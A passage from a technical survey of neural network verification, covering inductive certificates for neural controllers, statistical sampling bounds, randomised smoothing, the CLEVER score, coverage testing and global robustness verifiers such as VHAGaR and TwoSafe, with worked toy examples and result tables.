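The tools also use simulation, but not as proof. CORA first simulates random runs to look for violations. If it finds one, it rechecks that run with sound bounds, because rounding and approximation in the simulation could have produced a false violation.

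### The model of the surroundings

A proof about a controller also depends on the equations for everything outside the network. A benchmark based on the aircraft collision avoidance system VerticalCAS assumes that both aircraft keep a constant horizontal course and that the pilot follows each advisory with certain accelerations. A proof on this benchmark covers only encounters that meet these assumptions.

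Sometimes the model is itself a neural network. In lsnc_relu, a small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's motion, so the verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. Yang and colleagues also require a piecewise linear model, and note that a proof for the real system would still have to account for a learned model's error.

Invariants differ in how much error they tolerate. Suppose the real system in the one-number example can differ from the rule by up to 0.01 at each step. The set x ≤ 1 is then no longer closed, since 1 can go to 1.01. The set x ≤ 0.5 is still closed, and would be even with errors of up to 0.5, because the rule sends every state in it to 0. The largest invariant certifies the most states, but even a small error in the model can mean it is no longer closed.

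The guarantee also depends on how the model treats time. Yang and colleagues' conditions apply to a system that moves in discrete steps, so they do not cover what a continuously moving vehicle does between steps. Most of the tools in Sasaki and colleagues' competition model the motion between steps and hold the controller's output constant until its next decision. One tool, immrax, treats the controller as reacting continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different system from the benchmark's.

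### The edge of the state space

The verifier needs a finite input region, so certificates need a bounded state space, and the choice of bounds can undermine the proof. In the one-number example, suppose the verifier checks only states from 0 to 1.2 and the certificate is V(x) = 1.05 − x, which certifies states from 1.05 upwards.

These bounds satisfy both of Yang and colleagues' conditions. Every state up to 1.2 is safe. The state after any certified state is at least 1.1, so V is still negative there. But the state 1.2 leads to 1.4, which is unsafe and lies outside the range the verifier checked.

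Yang and colleagues' definitions exclude this case by assuming that a step never leaves the state space. Anyone applying the method has to verify this assumption, for example by checking that every certified state leads to another state within the bounds. Widening the bounds to run from 0 to 2 would also reveal the error here, because the state 1.3 has a negative V but is unsafe, so the first condition fails.

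### The search for an invariant

Checking a proposed invariant is an ordinary verification problem, but finding one is harder. Jacoby and colleagues note that finding invariants is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can do it in every case. Practical tools therefore look only for invariants of a chosen form, such as linear limits or the region where a trained network's output is negative, and can fail to find one even when the system is safe.

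One response is to build the invariant from smaller pieces. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, infer invariants component by component for complex systems in general. Zhou and Tripakis (2024), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, apply a compositional method to neural controllers that run without a time limit. They treat the stateless controller separately from its environment, which carries the state from one step to the next.

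The size of the state space is a more immediate obstacle. Yang and colleagues report that verifying even a fairly small certificate with four state variables could take more than two hours, and that most earlier methods handled fewer than four. They reduced the time by training the networks to have fewer linear pieces, and verified certificates for all nine of their tasks, which have up to six state variables.

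## Generalising from sampled inputs

Testing a network on randomly chosen inputs can put an upper bound on how often it is wrong, but cannot prove that it is right on every input. This is statistical induction, so the bound may be wrong, but the tester can keep the chance of that small.

### The basic bound

Let D be a distribution over inputs, and let q be the unknown probability that the network fails on an input drawn from D. If a tester draws n inputs independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were greater than p, this probability would be less than (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester therefore solves

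(1 − p)ⁿ = δ

for n and rounds up. If all n inputs pass, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is at most p.

At 95% confidence, n is 299 for p = 0.01 and roughly 3/p when p is small, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million samples.

The bad inputs in the toy network cover exactly 1% of the range from 0 to 1. A uniform sample of 100 inputs misses them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a sample of 299 misses them just under 5% of the time. When the larger sample misses them, the tester correctly concludes that the failure probability is at most 1%, but the network still does not have the property.

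The 95% confidence level means that a network with a failure probability above p would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a network which passed is within the limit, because that also depends on how common networks above the limit were among those tested.

The sample size, unlike the size of a grid, does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so 299 samples are enough for a 1% limit on any network. But when there are many dimensions, a fault can be far too small for sampling to find. If a hidden counterexample in SoundnessBench fills about 10⁻⁸² of its region, as estimated earlier, a tester would need about 3 × 10⁸² samples for a 95% chance of hitting it.

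When some of the samples fail, the tester can estimate the failure probability from the share that do. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, give a standard sample size for this, which keeps the error within θ with confidence 1 − γ:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 samples. This is far more than 299 because the formula has to hold for any true probability, including those near one half, where chance variation is greatest. Cardelli and colleagues also use a sharper bound that needs far fewer samples when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

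### The choice of distribution

All these claims depend on D. If the toy network's inputs are uniform between 0.3 and 0.4, it fails 10% of the time, and if they are uniform between 0.4 and 1, it never fails. An adversary who knows about the fault can make the network fail every time by submitting 0.33.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions and that practical networks are unlikely to meet worst-case definitions. They propose requiring a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs it will receive. Cardelli and colleagues object that safety-critical applications usually need a worst-case analysis, because adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space. The probabilistic requirement suits failures that happen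 by chance, whereas worst-case analysis suits deliberate attacks.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error over its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it receives in use. They point out that this error matches a measure already used in the safety standard IEC 61508, the probability that a system fails on a random demand. They recommend statistical guarantees because failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect model seems unlikely.

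Many experiments instead draw inputs uniformly from a ball around a test image. This is convenient, but a camera does not add independent uniform noise to every pixel, so the result is not the network's failure rate in use.

### Estimating rare failures

Plain sampling is slow when failures are rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches the failures in stages.

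1. Draw N inputs from D and compute their margins.
2. Find the level that separates the lowest 10% of the margins from the rest, and discard the inputs above it.
3. Copy the remaining inputs at random until there are N again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin above the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero.
5. Multiply together the shares of inputs kept at each stage. The product estimates the failure probability.

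If a tenth of the inputs remain at each of 20 stages, the estimate is 10⁻²⁰. Computing it with Webb and colleagues' usual settings of 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps takes about 200 million runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need about 10²⁰ runs to find a single failure. If the network has no counterexamples, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and reports zero once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

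Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A complete verifier had already settled these properties, and 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight, even with ten billion samples. When ten billion samples all pass, the basic bound limits the failure probability to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence. That limit may well be correct for the eight missed properties, even though they are false.

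The estimates also provide information that a yes-or-no verdict lacks. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network while a certified training method made it robust at radii up to 0.1. The training also made failures rarer at radius 0.2, but at 0.3 they became more common again after about 20 passes through the data. The certification method ran out of memory at radii 0.2 and 0.3.

Splitting works when the margin falls gradually towards a failure. In the toy network, 98% of inputs have a margin of exactly 0.5, so no level separates the lowest 10% from the rest. The first stage discards nothing, and the search stalls. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that the method is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the margins have a continuous distribution and that each stage samples perfectly. In practice the copies in step 3 are not independent, so the basic bound's confidence level does not apply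 to a result of zero.

Webb and colleagues say that the method may be inappropriate against an effective adversary, since counterexamples can have a probability below the threshold, or even zero. For example, when the toy network's correct class scores exactly 1, the single bad point at x = 0.33 has probability zero.

Mangal and colleagues use bounds to find a region that contains every possible failure, then concentrate the samples there and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose that bounds on the toy network have ruled out failures everywhere except between 0.32 and 0.34. The network fails on half of that interval, so a few dozen samples would almost certainly find a failure. The estimated failure probability is the interval's share of the range multiplied by the share of samples that fail, which should come to about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

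Baluta and colleagues' tool PROVERO, from *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020), answers the simpler question of whether the failure probability is below a threshold set by the user. They tested it on 38 networks with between 3,000 and 50 million hidden units, using 36,971 test images in all. In a comparison with ERAN, a verifier based on sound bounds, PROVERO returned "yes" whenever ERAN proved robustness, and it gave results at all 11 perturbation sizes in a comparable time. However, PROVERO's "yes" is a weaker claim than ERAN's proof because it allows a small share of counterexamples.

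### Bounding millions of outputs at once

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, for example to separate road from pavement. For a CamVid street scene of 720 × 960 pixels and 12 classes, it computes 8,294,400 scores. Testing each pixel separately would weaken the claim about the whole image, because the small chances of error add up over 691,200 pixels.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues avoid this in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025) by using conformal inference, which sets a limit for a new value by ranking earlier ones. They reduce the network's whole output for each of m sampled inputs to one number, the largest scaled deviation of any score from a central value. The limit is the ℓ-th smallest of these numbers. If the samples are independent, the share of future inputs whose deviation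 falls within the limit follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution, whatever the network.

When ℓ = m, the limit is the largest number in the sample, and the confidence that more than 1 − p of future inputs stay within it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, the same as in the basic bound. Hashemi and colleagues take m = 200,000 and ℓ = 199,998, which gives confidence above 99.9999% that more than 99.99% of inputs stay within the limit.

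This simple version encloses the outputs in a box, which is usually much too large when there are millions of scores. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, a guide to the verifier NNV, describes how the method gets a tighter shape by combining sampling with verified bounds.

1. Train a small ReLU network to imitate the large one on altered versions of the image.
2. Use a sound verifier to compute a set that contains every output of the small network over the whole input region.
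3. Run both networks on fresh random inputs and use the ranking method to limit the difference between their outputs.
4. Enlarge the set from step 2 by this limit.
5. Mark a pixel as robust if, throughout the enlarged set, its original class scores higher than every other.

Step 2 is a proof about every input in the region, but step 3 relies on samples, so the final guarantee is statistical. It covers at least 99.99% of the inputs drawn from the chosen distribution, and the rest can include a counterexample.

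The small network became a bottleneck when more pixels could change. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), Hashemi and colleagues replaced it with a clipping block. They compress a sample of the large network's outputs to fewer dimensions, then take the smallest convex set that contains the compressed outputs. The clipping block moves any new output to the nearest point in that set, and the ranking method bounds how far outputs have to move. This needs no second network or verifier. The table shows their results, each with a stated confidence of 99.7%.

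| Images | Parameters | Output scores | Samples | Inputs covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid street scenes | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

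For Cityscapes, they used the simple box. The method can handle outputs of this size because the time it takes depends mainly on how long the network takes to run. Each image needs its own set of samples.

### Conformal prediction with verified bounds

Conformal methods more often produce a set of labels than a single label. They score each image in a labelled sample by 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For 90% coverage, they choose a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new image, they return every label whose score is within the threshold. The set contains the correct label with probability at least 90%, provided that the new image comes from the same distribution as the labelled sample, so the guarantee does not cover images altered by an attacker.

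Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, restore the guarantee with bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN, in either of two ways.

- **At prediction time**, a verifier computes a lower bound on each label's score over a ball around the image received. The program keeps the label if this bound is within the threshold. The unaltered image lies somewhere in the ball, so the correct label stays in the set whenever the ordinary method would have kept it for the unaltered image.
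- **At calibration time**, the verifier computes an upper bound on the correct label's score over a ball around each calibration image. These higher scores raise the threshold, and no verification is necessary afterwards.

Jeary and colleagues used PGD attacks to perturb test images by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other datasets. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives the share of sets that contained the correct label and the average number of labels per set.

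| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 labels | 89.0%, 6.7 labels | 88.6%, 38.2 labels |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 labels | 100%, 100 labels | 100%, 200 labels |
| Verified at prediction time | 98.6%, 4.5 labels | 97.1%, 22.5 labels | 95.8%, 72.5 labels |
| Verified at calibration time | 99.5%, 5.0 labels | 98.3%, 23.7 labels | 96.5%, 77.8 labels |

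The ordinary method fell slightly short of 90%, but a stronger attack might have lowered its result further. The verified methods far exceeded 90% and returned much larger sets, partly because their bounds are loose. Jeary and colleagues expect the bounds to be too loose to be useful for large networks.

RSCP+ averages scores over random noise. Its prediction sets in the table contain every possible label, so they are uninformative. Its predecessor had produced smaller sets, but other researchers found its formal guarantee invalid because it did not properly allow for the error in estimating those averages from samples. RSCP+ corrects this, which is why its sets are larger.

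The verified guarantee is worst-case over perturbations and statistical over images. It applies to the set of labels, so an attack may still change the network's top choice. Cardelli and colleagues combine worst-case and statistical reasoning differently, for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random. They draw many sets of weights, verify each resulting network over the whole input region, and estimate the probability that a network drawn this way is robust.

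### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee by sampling, but for a new classifier built from the original network. Let f be the original network's decision. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return after random noise has been added to the input:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c.

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns class c on the noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is more than one half, then g returns c at every input within a Euclidean distance of

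R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.42 when p is 0.8 and 1.16 when p is 0.99.

The proof looks for the worst f that is consistent with p. Suppose an attacker moves x by some vector of length d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and f may return c less often on the new cloud. Among all classifiers that return c with probability p on the old cloud, the one that does worst on the new cloud divides the input space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. It returns c on the new cloud with probability

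Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

which is more than one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Since this worst classifier could be the real f, no larger radius follows from p alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
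3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 uses new copies because reusing the first sample would make a class that came up often by chance look more likely than it is.

The sample size sets a ceiling on the radius. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error rate. This is the basic bound once more, rearranged. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 it gives p ≥ 0.99993 and a radius of about 3.8σ, even if f returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. A million samples would raise the ceiling only to about 4.3σ. (Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes about 10⁵ samples. The exact figure is nearer 220,000.)

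A larger σ raises the ceiling, but heavier noise makes images harder to classify. The table shows this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Euclidean radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Cohen and colleagues also list 19% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50. This looks like an error, since the largest radius they can certify with σ = 0.50 and their usual 100,000 samples is about 1.9.

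At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet images. It needs only the network's decisions, so it works with any architecture. Each certificate took 110 seconds.

These radii are not comparable with the maximum-norm radii in earlier sections. A full-size ImageNet input typically has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, so a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 contains a maximum-norm ball of radius only 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of one brightness step. The guarantee is much more useful against large changes to a few pixels. A Euclidean radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel value by the full 255 levels, or 100 values by 25 levels each.

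### Why the smoothing guarantee covers the worst case

The random noise in smoothing is part of the classifier, not a model of the attacker's behaviour. Sampling only estimates p at the centre of the ball. The theorem then covers every input in the ball, including any that an adversary picks. The estimate of p remains uncertain. With probability at most 0.1%, the lower bound on p is too high, in which case the radius may be too large.

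This guarantee applies to g and may be false for f, as the toy network shows. With σ = 0.1 and x = 0.33, a noisy copy of x lands among the bad inputs about 4% of the time, so f returns the correct class with probability 0.96. The theorem gives a radius of 0.175, so g is guaranteed to be right from 0.155 to 0.505. But f is wrong at 0.33, the centre of that interval. Smoothing has removed the fault, much as a rounding layer can.

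Anyone who relies on the certificate must therefore deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each decision. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions from within the certified radius by moving an input to where the top two classes are almost equally likely.

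Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about a smoothed classifier g, not the original network f. Setting the noise level σ to zero would make g the same as f, but the certified radius would also be zero. VeriVITAL contrasts smoothing with conformal inference, which gives a guarantee about f but only for inputs from a chosen distribution.

### The CLEVER score

CLEVER, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates a safe radius for the original network. It applies the Lipschitz rule described earlier, but with an estimate of the local constant (the steepest slope of the margin in a ball around x₀).

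1. Draw a batch of random points in the ball, compute the size of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a family with a finite upper limit, to the largest values.
4. Use the fitted upper limit as the Lipschitz constant.

Extreme value theory justifies this approach by showing that the distribution of the largest of many random values can approach only three families as the number of values grows. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the right end point of the fitted distribution is used as the estimate of the true maximum. This estimate can exceed every slope in the sample, so it is more cautious than taking the steepest one.

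The fit can extrapolate only from the sampled slopes. In the toy network, with x₀ = 0.6 and a ball of radius 0.3, the spike fills one thirtieth of the ball, so 100 samples miss it about 3% of the time. When they do, all the sampled slopes are zero and the estimated safe radius is the full 0.3, although the nearest bad input is only 0.265 away.

Ian Goodfellow raised a more serious objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). CLEVER tries to estimate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which an attack cannot give. Goodfellow showed that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate this distance. CLEVER can therefore make a network look more robust than it is in the same cases where attacks do.

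If a network has a rounding layer, for example, the sampled slopes are all zero, however close a change of class may be. CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, which have no jumps. But replacing each jump with an extremely steep ramp would make the function Lipschitz continuous, and random samples would still almost never land on a ramp.

CLEVER's developers, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), responded later that year with *On Extensions of CLEVER*, which handles such layers by substituting a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They demonstrated this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. They also derived a second version of the score from a new guarantee, which requires the classifier to be twice differentiable and so excludes ReLU networks.

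Like an adaptive attack, the substitution helps when the evaluator knows which layer is masking the gradients. The score is still not a lower bound, because the evaluator has to estimate the steepest slope from samples. Huang and colleagues list CLEVER among methods with statistical guarantees, which they define as having a quantified error tolerance. Cohen and colleagues' certificates and the basic bound fit that definition better, because each has an explicit error probability for a finite sample.

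### Test coverage

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Researchers have adapted the idea to neural networks. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Huang and colleagues describe several others, including one adapted from MC/DC, a criterion used in aviation software, and surprise coverage, which is based on how far the tests differ from the training data. The rationale for all of them is that tests with high coverage exercise more of the network's behaviour and so are less likely to miss faults.

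In the toy network, a single test at x = 1 activates all three hidden units, so neuron coverage is 100%. A second test at x = 0.2 leaves all three inactive, and the network passes both tests.

A stricter criterion would require a test for every pattern of active and inactive units that can occur. The inputs 0.2, 0.321, 0.339 and 0.5 cover all four patterns, with margins of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. The network passes again, although two of the four linear pieces contain bad inputs. A proof requires the lowest margin on every piece, and one test per piece does not find it.

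Coverage can still help find faults. The two middle patterns occur only inside the spike, and half the inputs with each pattern are bad. A tester who picked one input at random for each pattern would find the fault 75% of the time, whereas four uniform samples would find it 4% of the time. This works because the fault coincides with rare patterns, which may not be true of other networks.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that coverage measures carry over from software to neural networks, because a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning of its own. They warn that the measures are "potentially uncorrelated with the properties to be tested".

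High coverage does not support a statistical conclusion either. The basic bound requires independent samples from a known distribution, but a coverage-guided tester chooses each input to activate parts of the network that earlier inputs did not. If 299 such tests all pass, the tester cannot conclude that the failure probability is below 1%. That claim would require a separate random sample.

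## From proofs about single inputs to the whole network in use

Even a correct proof that a network is robust around one image can leave most of the network's behaviour unverified. Inputs in use may lie outside the region the proof covers, the proven property may not be the one that matters to the user, and the deployed program may not compute exactly the function in the proof.

### How little of the input space local certificates cover

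Suppose a verifier proved a network robust in a ball of radius 8/255 around each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each ball is at most 16/255 wide in each of 3,072 coordinates, so together the balls fill at most 10,000 × (16/255)³⁰⁷² of the space of possible images, which is less than 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹.

Volume is the wrong measure, though, because nearly all of the input space is noise. An image with every pixel chosen at random looks like static, and no camera will produce it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will receive in use, which are usually a small part of that space. These inputs usually have no precise definition, so researchers approximate them with small regions around known examples.

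Such regions also miss most natural inputs. Two photographs of the same car taken a second apart usually differ by more than eight brightness steps in at least one pixel, which is enough to put the second photograph outside the first one's ball. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) add in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness* that robustness in many neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in an unseen one. In the toy network, for example, the proof for inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 gives no information about 0.33.

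If the test images are an independent sample from some distribution, certified accuracy estimates how often the same verifier would certify a new image from that distribution. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, the error with 10,000 images is at most 1.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Kaulen's narrower CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, so the network should classify correctly, and the verifier certify, between 64.7% and 67.4% of new images. Sampling is needed only for the choice of image, because each proof covers every small change to its image. The estimate and its error bound no longer hold if the developers used the test images to choose the network, or if the images in use come from a different source.

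The estimate does not identify which new images are robust. An operator could find out by running the verifier on each image as it arrives, but a verifier that needs minutes per image is too slow for most uses.

Direct, discretised and attack-based guarantees all have the coverage problem, because each applies only to a chosen region. A guarantee based on a sample of the inputs in use extends beyond the test images but allows exceptions. The controller certificates proved by induction avoid the problem where their conditions hold over the whole state space.

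### Defining global robustness

No useful classifier is globally robust in the obvious sense, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, to receive the same class. The class must change somewhere on a straight line between two inputs of different classes, and inputs on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together. In the toy network, 0.324 and 0.326 are only 0.002 apart and receive different classes.

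One way round this is to limit how far the scores can move. A network meets this weaker definition if changing the input by at most ε never changes a score by more than δ. If the limit holds for every score, the top class's lead over any other falls by at most 2δ, so any input with a lead above 2δ keeps its class.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead build the lead into the definition. Their measure of confidence is the margin, but for the class that the network chooses rather than the correct one. They require that

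for every input x with confidence at least δ, no allowed change to x alters its class.

They then look for the smallest δ at which this holds. In the toy network with ε = 0.001, the smallest δ is 0.1. The slope is never steeper than 100, so a change of 0.001 can remove at most 0.1 of the lead.

A weakness of the definition appears at ε = 0.01. The input 0.32 has a confidence of 0.5, the highest the network gives any input, and moving it to 0.33 changes its class. The property therefore holds only for δ above 0.5, when it covers no inputs.

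### VHAGaR

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the most confidently classified input that an allowed change can push into another class. The smallest safe threshold δ is just above the confidence for that input.

1. Write two copies of the network as one mixed-integer program. One copy takes an unknown image, and the other takes the same image after the change.
2. Add relations between matching neurons in the two copies. If the change brightens the image, for example, every pixel in the second copy is at least as large as in the first, and some later neurons keep this order.
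3. Run a gradient-based attack from 10,000 starting images at once, altering both the images and the changes applied to them. The most confident image that it fools gives a lower bound on δ. The on/off states shared by most of the fooled images give the solver hints about where to search.
4. Have the solver maximise the confidence of the unknown image, subject to the changed image receiving another class. The solver keeps an upper and a lower bound, so the user can stop it at any time.

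VHAGaR supports changes of up to ε in every pixel and six other kinds of change, such as rotation and blacking out a square. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested it on networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, allowing three hours for each pair of original and target class. The table gives some of their average results. Confidences are percentages of the highest confidence that any image can reach, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

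| Network | Neurons | Allowed change | Bounds on smallest safe δ | Most confident image in the dataset | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 in every pixel | 57–58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 in every pixel | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 in every pixel | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | Rotation by 10° | 79% | 42% | 1.6 |
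| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 in every pixel | 30–59% | 46% | 178 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664 | Any change to a patch of up to 5 × 5 pixels | 29–34% | 43% | 35 |

The running time depends on more than the number of neurons. VHAGaR found the exact bound for the largest network in about five minutes but timed out on a network a quarter of that size.

The guarantees cover few real images. For rotation by 10°, an image needs 79% of the maximum confidence for the guarantee to apply, but the most confident image in the dataset reaches only 42% on average. Over all the experiments, the proved bound averaged 0.9 times the confidence of the dataset's most confident image, so a typical proof covers only images with confidence close to that image's.

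VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds were 1.9 percentage points apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen adapted to the same task. On the MNIST networks, Marabou's average upper bound was always above 100%, the maximum possible confidence.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated δ by testing 70,000 images from each dataset. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as these estimates, so changes can fool these networks at much higher confidence than those tests suggest. Some of the images involved may be meaningless noise, because VHAGaR considers every possible image. They note that the definition could cover only meaningful images if someone could describe that set formally.

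### Later global verifiers

Another line of work measures confidence as the softmax probability of the top class. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) approximates softmax with linear pieces, joins two copies of the network, and passes the result to Marabou. The approximation error grows with the number of classes, so the method handles only two to five classes.

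*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that error by working with the scores. If softmax gives a class more than τ, every other class has less than 1 − τ, so the top score leads each of the others by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, computes one zonotope for each copy of the network and a third for the difference between them. The third gives tighter limits on the difference than subtracting the first two would.

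When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the input space into parts that overlap slightly. Without the overlap, two inputs on opposite sides of a cut would never appear in the same part, and the verifier would miss any change of class between them.

Athavale and colleagues also weaken the definition. The one-sided version forbids any change from a confident decision to another class. The two-sided version forbids such a change only if the network is also confident in the second decision, which suits systems that send uncertain cases to a person. The table gives some of their results with a two-hour time limit.

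| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | ε | τ | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved, 58 s |
| Particle classifier | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 s | Proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Activity recogniser | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
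| Activity recogniser | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Refuted, 11 s |
| Activity recogniser | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved, 11 s |

The activity recogniser, which identifies walking, standing and other activities from sensor readings, is the largest of these networks but one of the easiest to verify. Its training penalised large weights, which is known to help verification, and none of its proofs needed splitting. ACAS Xu needed up to 168,798 splits, even though the region allowed only a narrow range for three of the five inputs.

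VHAGaR, an earlier global verifier, handled 2,077 neurons, although with a different measure of confidence. Athavale and colleagues overlook it when they describe earlier global verifiers as limited to tens of neurons.

A proof can be empty because no input reaches the confidence it requires. TwoSafe found inputs that reached it for every network except ACAS Xu, so it is unclear whether the ACAS Xu proofs cover anything. The same problem occurred in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), which studies networks that are built from logic gates and take strings of bits as input. When up to four or five bits of each numerical input could flip, the smallest safe confidence on one dataset was higher than any that a valid input produced.

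*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to bounding how much a score can change. Its tool, SABRE, tracks the difference between a neuron's values in two runs and splits on whether that difference is positive or negative. If one run's input to a ReLU is larger by d, its output is larger by something between 0 and d. Even after every split, the output difference is known only to lie within a range, so the method is incomplete.

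SABRE and the bounding method it starts from settled 319 of 817 problems, on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. These networks are larger than VHAGaR's, but in the image problems both inputs had to lie at most 12/256 from one seed image. Those results therefore cover only pairs of inputs inside a small box and have the same coverage problem as local certificates.

### Robust and wrong

Robustness does not imply correctness, since a network that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust. The toy network is robustly wrong at x = 0.33. It gives every input from 0.329 to 0.331 the wrong class, with a lead of at least 0.4. A global proof with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.2 would succeed even though the network misclassifies 1% of its inputs.

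Certified accuracy excludes stable but wrong decisions on the test set, where the labels are known. A new image has no known label, so its certificate can guarantee only that the decision is stable.

Even when the label at the centre is correct, the robustness property assumes that every input in the ball should have that label, which is false when the ball is too large. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, the ball around every image contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it cannot be robust at this ε around correctly classified images of two different digits.

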